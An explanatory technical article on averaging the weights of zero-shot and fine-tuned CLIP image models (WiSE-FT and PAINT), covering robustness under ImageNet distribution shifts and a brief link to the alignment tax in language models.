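# Averaging zero-shot and fine-tuned weights: robustness in vision models and what carried over to language model alignment

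## What fine-tuning does to a zero-shot vision model

Weight interpolation merges two versions of a neural network into a third by averaging their weights. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a network learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output, and there are often hundreds of millions of them. If two networks have the same layout, each weight in one can be averaged with the matching weight in the other, which gives a network of the same size. Around 2021, computer vision researchers used this old idea to reduce a side effect of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to one job. Fine-tuning made image classifiers better on the kind of pictures it used but often worse on other pictures of the same things. WiSE-FT, which averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning, recovered most of that loss and often beat both original models.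 Others later tried the same averaging on language models, which can lose abilities when developers train them to give the answers people want.

### CLIP, a classifier built from sentences

An ordinary image classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled examples, usually those in ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images collected from the internet together with their accompanying text. CLIP consists of two networks trained together. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length.

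At each training step, CLIP's two encoders process a batch of N = 32,768 image-text pairs, and the similarity of every image to every text gives an N × N grid of scores. Training adjusts both encoders with the sole objective of scoring the N true pairs high and the N² − N mismatched pairs low.

That skill is enough for classification. To sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, researchers write a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a lemon.", and run the sentences through the text encoder. The resulting vectors form the columns of a matrix W. If g(x) is the picture's vector, the class scores are g(x)ᵀW, and the model picks the class with the highest score. The last layer of an ordinary classifier does the same arithmetic, but it learns W from labelled pictures instead of getting it from text. CLIP can therefore classify ImageNet pictures before any training on ImageNet, and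 researchers call such a model zero-shot.

Using "A photo of a …" instead of the bare class name raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 phrasings added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on all 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images. Zero-shot CLIP was weak on specialised tasks, such as reading satellite images, counting objects or spotting tumours in lymph nodes, which is one reason to fine-tune it.

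### One lemon, six collections

The target distribution is the kind of data on which a model is fine-tuned, here ImageNet's photographs. A shifted distribution poses the same task with pictures from elsewhere. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, the paper that introduced WiSE-FT, illustrate the difference with lemons. ImageNet's lemons are photographs, since its annotators had instructions to leave out paintings and drawings. Five other test sets have lemons too:

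- ImageNet-V2 has lemons much like the originals. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection process as closely as they could to get 10,000 new images, and the classifiers of the day still lost 11 to 14 points.
- ImageNet-R has lemons in art, embroidery, toys and the like. It holds 30,000 such renditions from 200 classes, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, gathered mostly from the photo site Flickr.
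- ImageNet Sketch has black-and-white drawings of lemons. For each of the 1,000 classes, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, ran an image search for "sketch of" the class name and kept 50 pictures.
- ObjectNet has lemons in odd places and positions. Paid workers photographed objects in their own homes, with rotation, background and viewpoint assigned at random, as Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, explain. Of its 313 classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet's.
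- ImageNet-A has real, unaltered photographs of lemons that an older classifier got wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, discarded every candidate that a ResNet-50 recognised and hand-picked 7,500 clear images from the rest, covering 200 classes.

Nobody has added noise or blur to these images to fool a classifier, and people have little trouble classifying them. "Natural Adversarial Examples", which introduced ImageNet-A, reports human accuracy of about 90% on that set.

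### Effective robustness

Accuracy on shifted images can be a misleading measure of robustness because it partly reflects how good the classifier is overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops 14 percentage points between the two tests, compared with 5 for the first.

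To separate the two, Taori and colleagues used a regularity in their data. They took 78 models that had trained on ImageNet without any special robustness technique and plotted each one's shifted accuracy against its standard accuracy. On several of the test sets the points fell close to a line. That line is the baseline trend β: given a model's accuracy on the target distribution, β returns the shifted accuracy one should expect from an ordinary model. Effective robustness is the distance above the line,

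ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f)),

where Acc_ref is the accuracy of model f on the target distribution and Acc_shift its accuracy on the shifted one. An ordinary model has a ρ of about zero.

The trend is straightest when one first converts each accuracy p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For ImageNet-V2, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, give the fit as

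logit(β(x)) = 0.9225 × logit(x) − 0.4896.

Zero-shot CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet, which has a logit of 1.164. Multiplying by 0.9225 and subtracting 0.4896 gives 0.584, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 64.2% on ImageNet-V2. CLIP actually scored 70.1%, so its effective robustness there is 5.9 points. That is much higher than the 1.1 to 2.1 points of the exceptions that Taori and colleagues single out on this type of shift among the more accurate of their 204 models.

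A technique can raise effective robustness, ρ, while lowering both accuracies, so Taori and colleagues also track relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the technique produces. The baseline also has a different shape for each test set. On ImageNet-A it bends sharply at the accuracy of a ResNet-50, because the test set was filtered using a ResNet-50. Effective robustness is still used despite these limits. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of vision transformers, uses it as an outcome measure with a preregistered threshold of one point.

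### The first reports of lost robustness

Radford and colleagues noticed the problem in the paper that introduced CLIP. They kept the image encoder fixed and fitted a new matrix W to ImageNet's labelled training images. This is the mildest common form of fine-tuning. The averages over the five shifts come from Wortsman and colleagues.

| Accuracy (%) | Zero-shot CLIP | New linear classifier | Change |
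|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 | +9.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.1 | 75.9 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 84.2 | −4.7 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.2 | 57.4 | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | 70.0 | 66.2 | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.3 | −1.9 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.3 | 71.8 | −1.5 |

The new classifier gained 9.2 points on ImageNet, equal to roughly three years of progress in the field at the time, but average accuracy on the shifted sets did not improve. Accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2, a near copy of ImageNet, and fell on the other four sets. Even on ImageNet-V2, CLIP lost nearly all of its robustness advantage. By the fit above, an ordinary model with 85.4% on ImageNet should score 75.8% on ImageNet-V2, and the new classifier scored 75.9%, so its effective robustness fell from 5.9 points to 0.1.

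Radford and colleagues also fitted classifiers on 1, 2, 4 and up to 128 labelled images per class, and effective robustness shrank as the number rose. For small training sets, they tried adding a penalty that pulled the new W towards the one built from text, but tuning often made the penalty so strong that the result was just the zero-shot classifier again.

They did not claim to know why this happened, but one suspicion was that the new classifier exploited patterns that hold only in ImageNet. They also asked whether the effect would appear when fine-tuning changes the whole network. Wortsman and colleagues found a stronger effect when they trained all of CLIP's image encoder along with W. ImageNet accuracy reached 86.2%, but the average over the five shifts fell to 68.6%, from 73.4% in their own run of the zero-shot model.

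Andreassen and colleagues took networks that Google had pre-trained on JFT, a collection of some 300 million labelled images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet, and computed effective robustness after every pass through the training data. It rose at first, peaked partway through, and then declined. Networks that started from random weights had almost none at any point. At the end of training, one large model had no effective robustness left on ImageNet-V2 but kept some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. The decline is easy to miss because accuracy on both the target and the shifted images can still be rising during it.

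Their work also narrows down where CLIP's robustness advantage comes from. They matched JFT's classes to ImageNet's so that they could run one of the pre-trained networks on ImageNet without fine-tuning it. The network, which had never trained on captions, was about 5 points less accurate than CLIP but equally robust for its accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that language explains CLIP's robustness, and it suggests that not training on the target data matters a good deal.

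Stopping fine-tuning at the peak would preserve robustness but sacrifice target accuracy, so Andreassen and colleagues looked for a way to keep both. They tried a replay buffer, which mixes pre-training images into fine-tuning to maintain accuracy on the original data. In a test with a small network pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% without the buffer and only to 63% with it. But effective robustness on CIFAR-10's shifted counterpart vanished even with the buffer. Reusing the pre-training class labels did no better, and neither did changing the order of easy and hard examples.

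### Averaging the two sets of weights

Weight interpolation leaves fine-tuning alone and works on its result. Write θ₀ for all the parameters of the zero-shot model and θ₁ for all the parameters after fine-tuning. The two models are the endpoints, and the merged model has parameters

θ = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ₁.

The mixing coefficient α is the fine-tuned model's share of the average, so α = 0 gives the zero-shot model and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Suppose a model had only two parameters, with values (2.0, −1.0) before fine-tuning and (3.0, −0.6) after. The merged model has (2.5, −0.8) at α = 0.5 and (2.25, −0.9) at α = 0.25. Trying another α requires no new training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than either of the two models. An output ensemble, which averages the two models' predictions, generally has to run both.

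CLIP suits this procedure because it has a classification layer, W, before fine-tuning. A conventional pre-trained network gets its ImageNet layer only during fine-tuning, so that layer has no earlier version to average with. If fine-tuning changes only W, the merged model's scores equal the average of the two models' scores, because g(x)ᵀW is linear in W. If the encoder changes too, this equality no longer holds, and there is no general reason to expect the merged model to perform well.

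Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points gives a network that does no better than a random classifier, as Wortsman and colleagues note from earlier work. For example, take a network with one input x and two hidden units, each of which multiplies x by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero. Let the first unit have input weight 1 and output weight 1, and the second −1 and −1. The network's output is x. Now swap the two units. The output is still x, but every weight has changed sign, so averaging the two networks makes every weight zero and the output is always 0. Large networks have vastly more equivalent arrangements like these, and nothing makes two training runs from different random starting points settle on the same one.

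Fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights, so each unit begins with the role it already had. In practice, accuracy stays high along the straight line between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights, a property called linear mode connectivity.

Researchers also average several models fine-tuned separately from the same starting point. The formula is similar, but the purpose differs. That average includes only models trained for the target task, whereas WiSE-FT averages the fine-tuned model with the original to recover the original's robustness.

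### The same question for language models

A newly pre-trained language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers usually change that in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains it further towards answers that people prefer, typically using a second model, the reward model, that predicts those preferences. Either stage can weaken some of the model's other abilities, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. As with vision models, the question is whether averaging the weights from before and after this training restores those abilities while keeping what the training added. Here α = 0 is the earlier model and α = 1 the aligned one. Radford and colleagues had already wondered whether zero-shot language models such as the GPT family would be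 as robust as CLIP, and Wortsman and colleagues, who tested only image classification, expected their findings to extend to language. The two cases differ in one respect, because a fine-tuned CLIP gets worse at the task it was trained for, such as recognising lemons, when the pictures are unfamiliar, whereas an aligned language model may get worse at tasks that its alignment training never covered.

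## The ImageNet experiments: averaging zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP weights

WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning, fine-tunes a model in the ordinary way and then averages the fine-tuned weights with the zero-shot weights. Wortsman and colleagues' code for the averaging step is a few lines long. It loads both sets of weights, checks that they have the same layout and averages them.

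Their main model is the largest CLIP network, ViT-L/14@336px, a vision transformer that reads images of 336 by 336 pixels in patches of 14 by 14. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet in two ways. Training only the classification layer W takes little compute because the image encoder stays fixed. Training the whole network takes much more compute but reaches higher ImageNet accuracy. For whole-network training, W starts as the matrix built from text, and both W and the encoder change over ten passes through the training photographs. For each variant, they tested 21 values of α, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, on ImageNet and the five shifted sets.

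### An even average of the whole network

These are the results for whole-network fine-tuning:

| Accuracy (%) | Zero-shot (α = 0) | Fine-tuned (α = 1) | Averaged (α = 0.5) | "Optimal α" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 90.3 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 | 72.1 |
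| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 | 81.0 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 | 77.4 |

At α = 0.5, the averaged model beat both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on all six test sets. It was 0.6 points better than the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and 8.3 points better on average across the distribution shifts. Its lead over the zero-shot model was 10.2 points on ImageNet and 3.5 on the shifts.

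Averaging helped most where fine-tuning had lowered accuracy the most. On ImageNet-A, fine-tuning had lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, and averaging raised it by 14.5. On ImageNet-R, accuracy had fallen by 9.2 points and rose by 9.6, so the averaged model was only slightly better than the zero-shot one. On ImageNet-V2, the near copy of ImageNet, fine-tuning had raised accuracy by 6.3 points, and averaging added another 2.7.

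A model can be more accurate than another on shifted images and still have lower effective robustness. The averaged model scored 86.8% on ImageNet. An ordinary model with that accuracy should score 77.7% on ImageNet-V2, according to the fit by Andreassen and colleagues. The averaged model scored 79.5%, so its effective robustness was 1.8 points, compared with 5.8 for the zero-shot model and −0.1 for the fine-tuned one. Averaging therefore kept about a third of the zero-shot model's effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. The averaged model was still the most accurate of the three on that test set, because it was so much better than the zero-shot model at the task in general.

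The "optimal α" column mixes several models, because Wortsman and colleagues took whichever α gave the best result on each line of the table. Accuracy peaked at an α between 0.6 and 0.7 on ImageNet, between 0.2 and 0.3 on ImageNet-R, and at 0.35 on the average of the shifts. The model at α = 0.35 scored 85.7% on ImageNet, less than the fine-tuned model, so no single model reached both 87.1% on ImageNet and 77.4% on the average of the shifts. Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, found a similar mismatch with a smaller CLIP model, whose best α was 0.5 for ImageNet and 0.3 for the shifts. Picking the best α for each test set also requires labelled images from that set, and people often lack these for the conditions in which a model will be used.

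The column for α = 0.5 describes one model and is the fairer measure. The choice of 0.5 was not entirely blind either, since the first version of the paper highlighted α = 0.4 and α = 0.75 instead. But the exact value mattered little:

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (%) | 76.6 | 80.4 | 84.2 | 86.2 | 86.8 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 86.2 |
| Average of the five shifts (%) | 73.3 | 75.5 | 77.1 | 77.3 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 71.2 | 68.6 |

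(The zero-shot average is 73.3 here and 73.4 above because the ObjectNet results differ slightly.) Every α from 0.4 to 0.95 matched or beat the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and beat it on the shifts. Giving the fine-tuned weights only a 10% share raised ImageNet accuracy by 3.8 points over the zero-shot model, and giving the zero-shot weights a 10% share raised average accuracy on the shifts by 2.6 points over the fine-tuned model.

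Choosing between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models by coin flip for each image would give the mean of their accuracies, 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the distribution shifts. The model with averaged weights scored 5.4 and 5.9 points higher, partly, it seems, because the two models make different mistakes.

In the abstract of their June 2022 paper at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, Wortsman and colleagues report an ImageNet gain of 1.6 points over earlier work. The table shows a smaller gain of 0.6 points at α = 0.5 because it compares against full fine-tuning of the same network.

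### Averaging only the classifier

Averaging only W amounts to an output ensemble at no extra cost. It worked too, but with a different balance.

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only, α = 1 | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Classifier only, α = 0.8 | 85.3 | 74.8 |
| Classifier only, α = 0.5 | 83.7 | 75.9 |
| Whole network, α = 1 | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Whole network, α = 0.8 | 86.9 | 73.3 |
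| Whole network, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Averaging the classifiers equally (α = 0.5) lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.5 points. A higher α, around 0.8, avoided that loss and raised accuracy on the distribution shifts by 2.2 points. The finding that α = 0.5 improves accuracy on the shifts without lowering it on ImageNet therefore holds for fine-tuning the whole network, but not for fine-tuning only the classifier.

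Before averaging, fine-tuning the whole network gave accuracy 4 points lower on the shifted images than training only a new classifier. After the fine-tuned weights were averaged equally with the zero-shot weights, whole-network fine-tuning was ahead on both ImageNet and the shifted images. A fine-tuned model's accuracy on shifted images is therefore a poor guide to how well the averaged model will perform.

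Because training a classifier takes little compute, Wortsman and colleagues also repeated this variant across the CLIP family, whose largest model used more than ten times the pre-training compute of the smallest. Averaging improved every model's accuracy on the distribution shifts.

### Videos, satellites and camera traps

Six more tests covered other kinds of shift. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust contain video frames. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 re-create CIFAR-10, as ImageNet-V2 re-creates ImageNet. In FMoW, the model classifies the use of land or buildings in satellite images from later years than the training images, and is scored on the region where it does worst. In iWildCam, the model identifies animals in camera-trap photos from new locations. The score is macro F1, which accounts for both missed animals and false identifications and gives every species equal weight.

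| Score on the shifted set (%) | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 | Gain over fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 | +9.0 |
| YTBB-Robust | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 | +23.2 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 | +1.7 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 | +2.1 |
| FMoW, worst region | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 | +3.5 |
| iWildCam | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | +6.2 |

The gains ranged from 1.7 to 23.2 points. On the corresponding target data, the averaged model often improved, gaining more than 3 points on iWildCam. Its largest loss was 0.3 points, on FMoW.

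On YTBB-Robust, fitting a new classifier had lowered the model's score by 29.3 points. The even average recovered 23.2 of those points, which still left it 6.1 points below the zero-shot model. On both video sets, the zero-shot model would have been the better choice for someone who cared only about the shifted images.

Zero-shot CLIP was weak on FMoW and iWildCam, scoring under 30% on both. Averaging its weights equally with the fine-tuned model's still improved results on new regions in FMoW and new camera locations in iWildCam. This may depend on the set-up, since *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that an equal average made fine-tuned models worse on iWildCam.

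### Gains without any shift

Averaging also improved accuracy on new images from the same source as the fine-tuning data. Wortsman and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the whole network separately on seven datasets, including ones of car models, textures, scenes (SUN397) and dishes (Food-101).

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Stanford Cars | Textures | SUN397 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
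| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 98.6 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 81.9 | 80.7 | 94.4 |
| α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 99.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 96.1 |

Averaging at α = 0.5 improved accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points. The fine-tuned models made few errors to begin with, and averaging removed 4% of them on ImageNet and up to 49% on CIFAR-10, with the other datasets in between. Wortsman and colleagues found this surprising because fine-tuning directly trains the model for accuracy on this kind of data, so moving halfway back to a model that was never trained on it should not help.

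Averaging has a similar effect on newer models. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a later CLIP-type model fine-tuned on 200 kinds of birds. Averaging its zero-shot and fine-tuned weights equally left the score on those birds at about 91% and raised the score on a separate bird collection from 71.6% to 82.3%.

Few applications have a training set as large as ImageNet, so they also fitted classifiers on 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 images per class. With one image per class, the new classifier was worse than zero-shot CLIP, and a small α worked best. With more images, the new classifier outperformed zero-shot CLIP, and the best α rose. At five images per class, WiSE-FT beat the better of zero-shot CLIP and the new classifier on all seven datasets, by 0.3 to 6.1 points.

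CoOp keeps CLIP's weights fixed and learns vectors to use in place of words in the class descriptions. With 16 ImageNet images per class and the smaller CLIP model ViT-B/16, CoOp reached 71.7% on ImageNet. WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 reached 72.4% when the whole network was fine-tuned and 73.0% when only the classifier was. On ImageNet-R, the whole-network version scored 3.2 points higher than CoOp.

### Models other than CLIP

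The original CLIP results might have been specific to CLIP, so Wortsman and colleagues repeated the experiments on three other models. Two of them, Google's ALIGN and BASIC, were also trained on images paired with text. The third, a vision transformer called ViT-H/14, was trained to sort the JFT photographs into about 18,000 labelled classes. To give it a zero-shot classifier for ImageNet, the researchers matched 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to JFT classes by hand and counted every picture from the other 27 as an error.

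Each cell below gives accuracy on ImageNet and then the average of the five shifts, after whole-network fine-tuning.

| Accuracy (%) | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3 / 58.1 | 81.3 / 53.8 | 81.7 / 63.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 76.6 / 73.3 | 86.2 / 68.6 | 86.8 / 76.9 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 / 74.6 | 88.2 / 75.0 | 86.3 / 78.4 |
| ViT-H/14, trained on JFT | 72.9 / 65.3 | 85.4 / 69.8 | 82.9 / 72.1 |
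| BASIC-M | 81.4 / 74.5 | 86.2 / 73.2 | 85.6 / 77.3 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 / 84.1 | 87.5 / 76.3 | 87.9 / 83.4 |

All six models did better on the shifts with an even average of the weights than with fine-tuning alone, but the effect on ImageNet accuracy varied. The even average lowered it by 2.5 points for the JFT model and 1.9 for ALIGN. For the JFT model, Wortsman and colleagues therefore highlighted α = 0.8, which gave 85.2% on ImageNet, 0.2 points below the fine-tuned model, and 72.0% on the shifts, 2.2 points above it. At the same α, ALIGN lost 0.2 points on ImageNet and gained 2.1 on the shifts.

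The JFT model is also unusual in that fine-tuning raised its average accuracy on the shifts, from 65.3% to 69.8%. Averaging the weights raised it further.

BASIC-L, the strongest zero-shot model of the six, needed a lower α. Fine-tuning reduced its accuracy on the shifts by 7.8 points, and averaging the weights equally recovered 7.1 of them, leaving it just short of the zero-shot model. At α = 0.2, it scored 87.5% on ImageNet, the same as the fine-tuned model, and 85.0% on the shifts, better than either the zero-shot or the fine-tuned model.

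### What the learning rate hides

The most important setting to choose before fine-tuning is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. People usually choose it by accuracy on held-out target data. Wortsman and colleagues showed that this method can miss large differences in robustness. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 for ten passes through the data with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, and again with 3 × 10⁻⁶. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift.

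Choosing the learning rate by ImageNet accuracy can even reduce accuracy under distribution shift. Raising the rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy under shift by 8.

WiSE-FT made the choice of learning rate much less important. Even for a model fine-tuned at the harmful rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, varying α produced a curve of ImageNet accuracy against accuracy on the shifts that was as good as or better than every result from changing the learning rate or the number of passes. Trying other values of α also takes far less compute than trying other learning rates, each of which requires a new training run.

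The default learning rate for fine-tuning the whole network was 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the "standard fine-tuning" baseline was rather fragile. For ViT-B/16, the equal-weight average scored 9.2 points higher than that baseline on the distribution shifts, but a lower learning rate alone could have produced a good part of this gain. The comparison with the best result from any setting is therefore stronger evidence for averaging than the comparison with one fine-tuned model.

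### Early stopping, penalties and other rivals

If staying close to the zero-shot weights is what helps, there are more direct ways to do it. One can stop training early, before the weights have moved far. Or one can add a penalty to the training objective,

λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

which grows with the squared distance between the current weights θ and the zero-shot weights θ₀. A larger λ holds the model closer to its start. Wortsman and colleagues tried both on ViT-B/16, and no stopping point or penalty strength matched the best curve from WiSE-FT. The penalised model has to compromise at every step of training. WiSE-FT lets fine-tuning run its full course and only then moves back towards θ₀.

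They tested more alternatives with the classifier-only variant, which needs less compute. Distillation trains the new classifier to match both the zero-shot model's predictions and the correct labels. It usually did slightly better than a distance penalty. They also tried common techniques against overfitting, such as weight decay, which keeps weights small, and label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence. They ran 64 random configurations for each of these. The results mostly fell along one shared curve, where accuracy on the shifts eventually fell as ImageNet accuracy rose. WiSE-FT either beat these methods or matched ones that needed more compute.

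Averaging the predictions of the two whole networks came closer to matching weight averaging, but took twice the compute. It improved on the fine-tuned model, though somewhat less than weight averaging did. Zhu and colleagues later measured that difference at 0.3 to 0.6 points on two CLIP models.

Unlike weight averaging, an output ensemble can combine models with different architectures. Wortsman and colleagues used one to combine zero-shot CLIP with EfficientNet-B6, which others had trained separately. EfficientNet-B6 alone scored 86.5% on ImageNet and 62.3% on the distribution shifts. Averaging its predictions equally with CLIP's gave 86.2% and 75.9%. CLIP can therefore improve the robustness of a model that was not fine-tuned from it.

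### Moving averages reach the same frontier

Only one alternative matched WiSE-FT's curve, and it too averages weights. An exponential moving average is a running blend that the training program updates after every step:

new average = d × old average + (1 − d) × current weights.

The decay d is just below 1, and the closer it is to 1, the longer old weights influence the average. Wortsman and colleagues tried two versions. In the first, a correction removes the effect of the starting value, so the average contains only weights from fine-tuning. This version improved accuracy on both ImageNet and the distribution shifts, and averaging its result with the zero-shot weights could add further robustness. The second version starts the running average at the zero-shot weights θ₀ and has no correction. Changing d in this version let them move along WiSE-FT's curve.

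A little algebra explains the match. Each step multiplies the share of θ₀ by d, so after T steps θ₀ still has a share of dᵀ. Write θ̄ for the corrected average of the fine-tuning weights. The uncorrected average is then

dᵀ × θ₀ + (1 − dᵀ) × θ̄,

which is WiSE-FT with α = 1 − dᵀ and with θ̄ in place of the final fine-tuned weights. Ten passes through ImageNet in batches of 512 pictures take about 25,000 steps. A decay of 0.99997, one of the values they tried, leaves θ₀ a share of about 0.47, so α is about 0.53. With a decay of 0.9999, the share falls to about 0.08 and α rises to 0.92.

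The two methods reach the same frontier because both mix in the zero-shot weights. The decay has to be set before training and interacts with the number of steps, but anyone who has kept both sets of weights can choose α after training.

### Limits, and four findings to test

Along each curve, the two endpoints are fixed and only α changes, so extra data or training cannot explain the gains. The pattern also held across several models and many datasets, so it is unlikely to be the result of a lucky test set.

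All of these tests, however, were image classification, where each picture has one correct class from a fixed list. The method also needs an original model that can already attempt the task, though the results on FMoW and iWildCam show that the model doesn't have to be good at it.

Wortsman and colleagues recommended an α of 0.5 when nothing is known about the domain, and left open how to choose the best value for a given distribution. There is still no standard method. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which describes a model for finding fashion products, picks α by trying ten values on the evaluation benchmarks themselves. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) starts from 0.5 and then fits a separate coefficient for each block of weights.

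Four findings from these experiments are specific enough to check in other settings, including language models:

- An even average can beat both endpoints. On the average of the five ImageNet shifts this was true of five of the six models, the exception being BASIC-L.
- Averaging need not cost accuracy on the target. At α = 0.5 this held for both CLIP models and BASIC-L, while the other three lost between 0.6 and 2.5 points on ImageNet.
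- An α of 0.5 is a safe default. For the two CLIP models, the best α improved the mean of ImageNet and shifted accuracy by at most 0.4 points over 0.5.
- Averaging after training gives a better trade-off than holding the model back during training. The evidence for whole-network fine-tuning comes from ViT-B/16 on ImageNet.

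## The patching experiments: adding tasks without losing old ones

WiSE-FT aims to keep a model accurate on a single task when the kind of image changes, so that a model fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs still recognises a lemon in a sketch. But CLIP can attempt any image classification task described in words, and fine-tuning it to read traffic signs may make it worse at recognising food or animals. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) asked whether averaging weights could add a task to CLIP without harming its other abilities. They called their method PAINT, for "patching with interpolation".

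The patching task is the task to improve, and a supported task is one on which the model already performs well and must continue to do so. When the two are unrelated, the realistic goal of averaging is to preserve accuracy on the supported task, since a model learns little about lemons from traffic signs. Averaging can do more when the tasks are related. For example, a model can learn about sketches of lemons from ImageNet photographs of them, so fine-tuning and averaging together can raise accuracy on the sketches.

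### A classifier made only from text

When WiSE-FT fine-tunes the whole network, it trains the classification layer W along with the image encoder. This suits a model with a single task, but a W trained on 43 types of traffic sign has 43 columns and can only sort images into those 43 classes.

PAINT keeps CLIP's text encoder frozen and trains only the image encoder. To fine-tune on traffic signs, the researchers build W from the names of the signs, as for zero-shot CLIP, and hold it fixed while training changes the image encoder's vectors. For any other task, they build another W from its class names. Freezing W also saves computation, and it made almost no difference to accuracy on the three tasks where Ilharco and colleagues compared it with training W.

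Averaging also works for models trained without text. In a side experiment, image classifiers trained only on ImageNet were given ten new classes for the digits 0 to 9 and fine-tuned on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After averaging, the models classified more than 99% of the digits correctly and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet.

### Nine tasks, one at a time

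Ilharco and colleagues chose which tasks to patch by comparing zero-shot CLIP with a linear classifier trained on each task's labelled images. A task needed patching if the trained classifier was more than 10 points better. Nine tasks qualified: car models, textures, two sets of satellite images (EuroSAT and RESISC45), traffic signs (GTSRB), the distance to the nearest vehicle (KITTI), handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and scenes (SUN397). The supported tasks were ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food-101 and STL-10 (a small set of animal and vehicle images).

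The researchers fine-tuned for only 2,000 steps, with 128 images per step. They then computed averaged models for values of α from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.05 and measured each on validation images kept out of both training and the final test. They chose the α with the highest mean of patching and supported accuracy. PAINT therefore needs labelled images from both the patching and supported tasks, but one supported task can stand in for the rest, and in most experiments that was ImageNet.

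Patching the largest model, ViT-L/14, separately on each of the nine tasks raised accuracy on that task by 15 to 60 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. The results for traffic signs show how this happens. Each cell gives accuracy on traffic signs and then on ImageNet.

| Accuracy (%) | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 32.4 / 63.4 | 48.1 / 63.3 | 78.5 / 62.8 | 96.8 / 60.0 |
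| ViT-L/14 | 50.6 / 75.5 | 65.6 / 75.6 | 89.6 / 75.5 | 98.4 / 75.3 |

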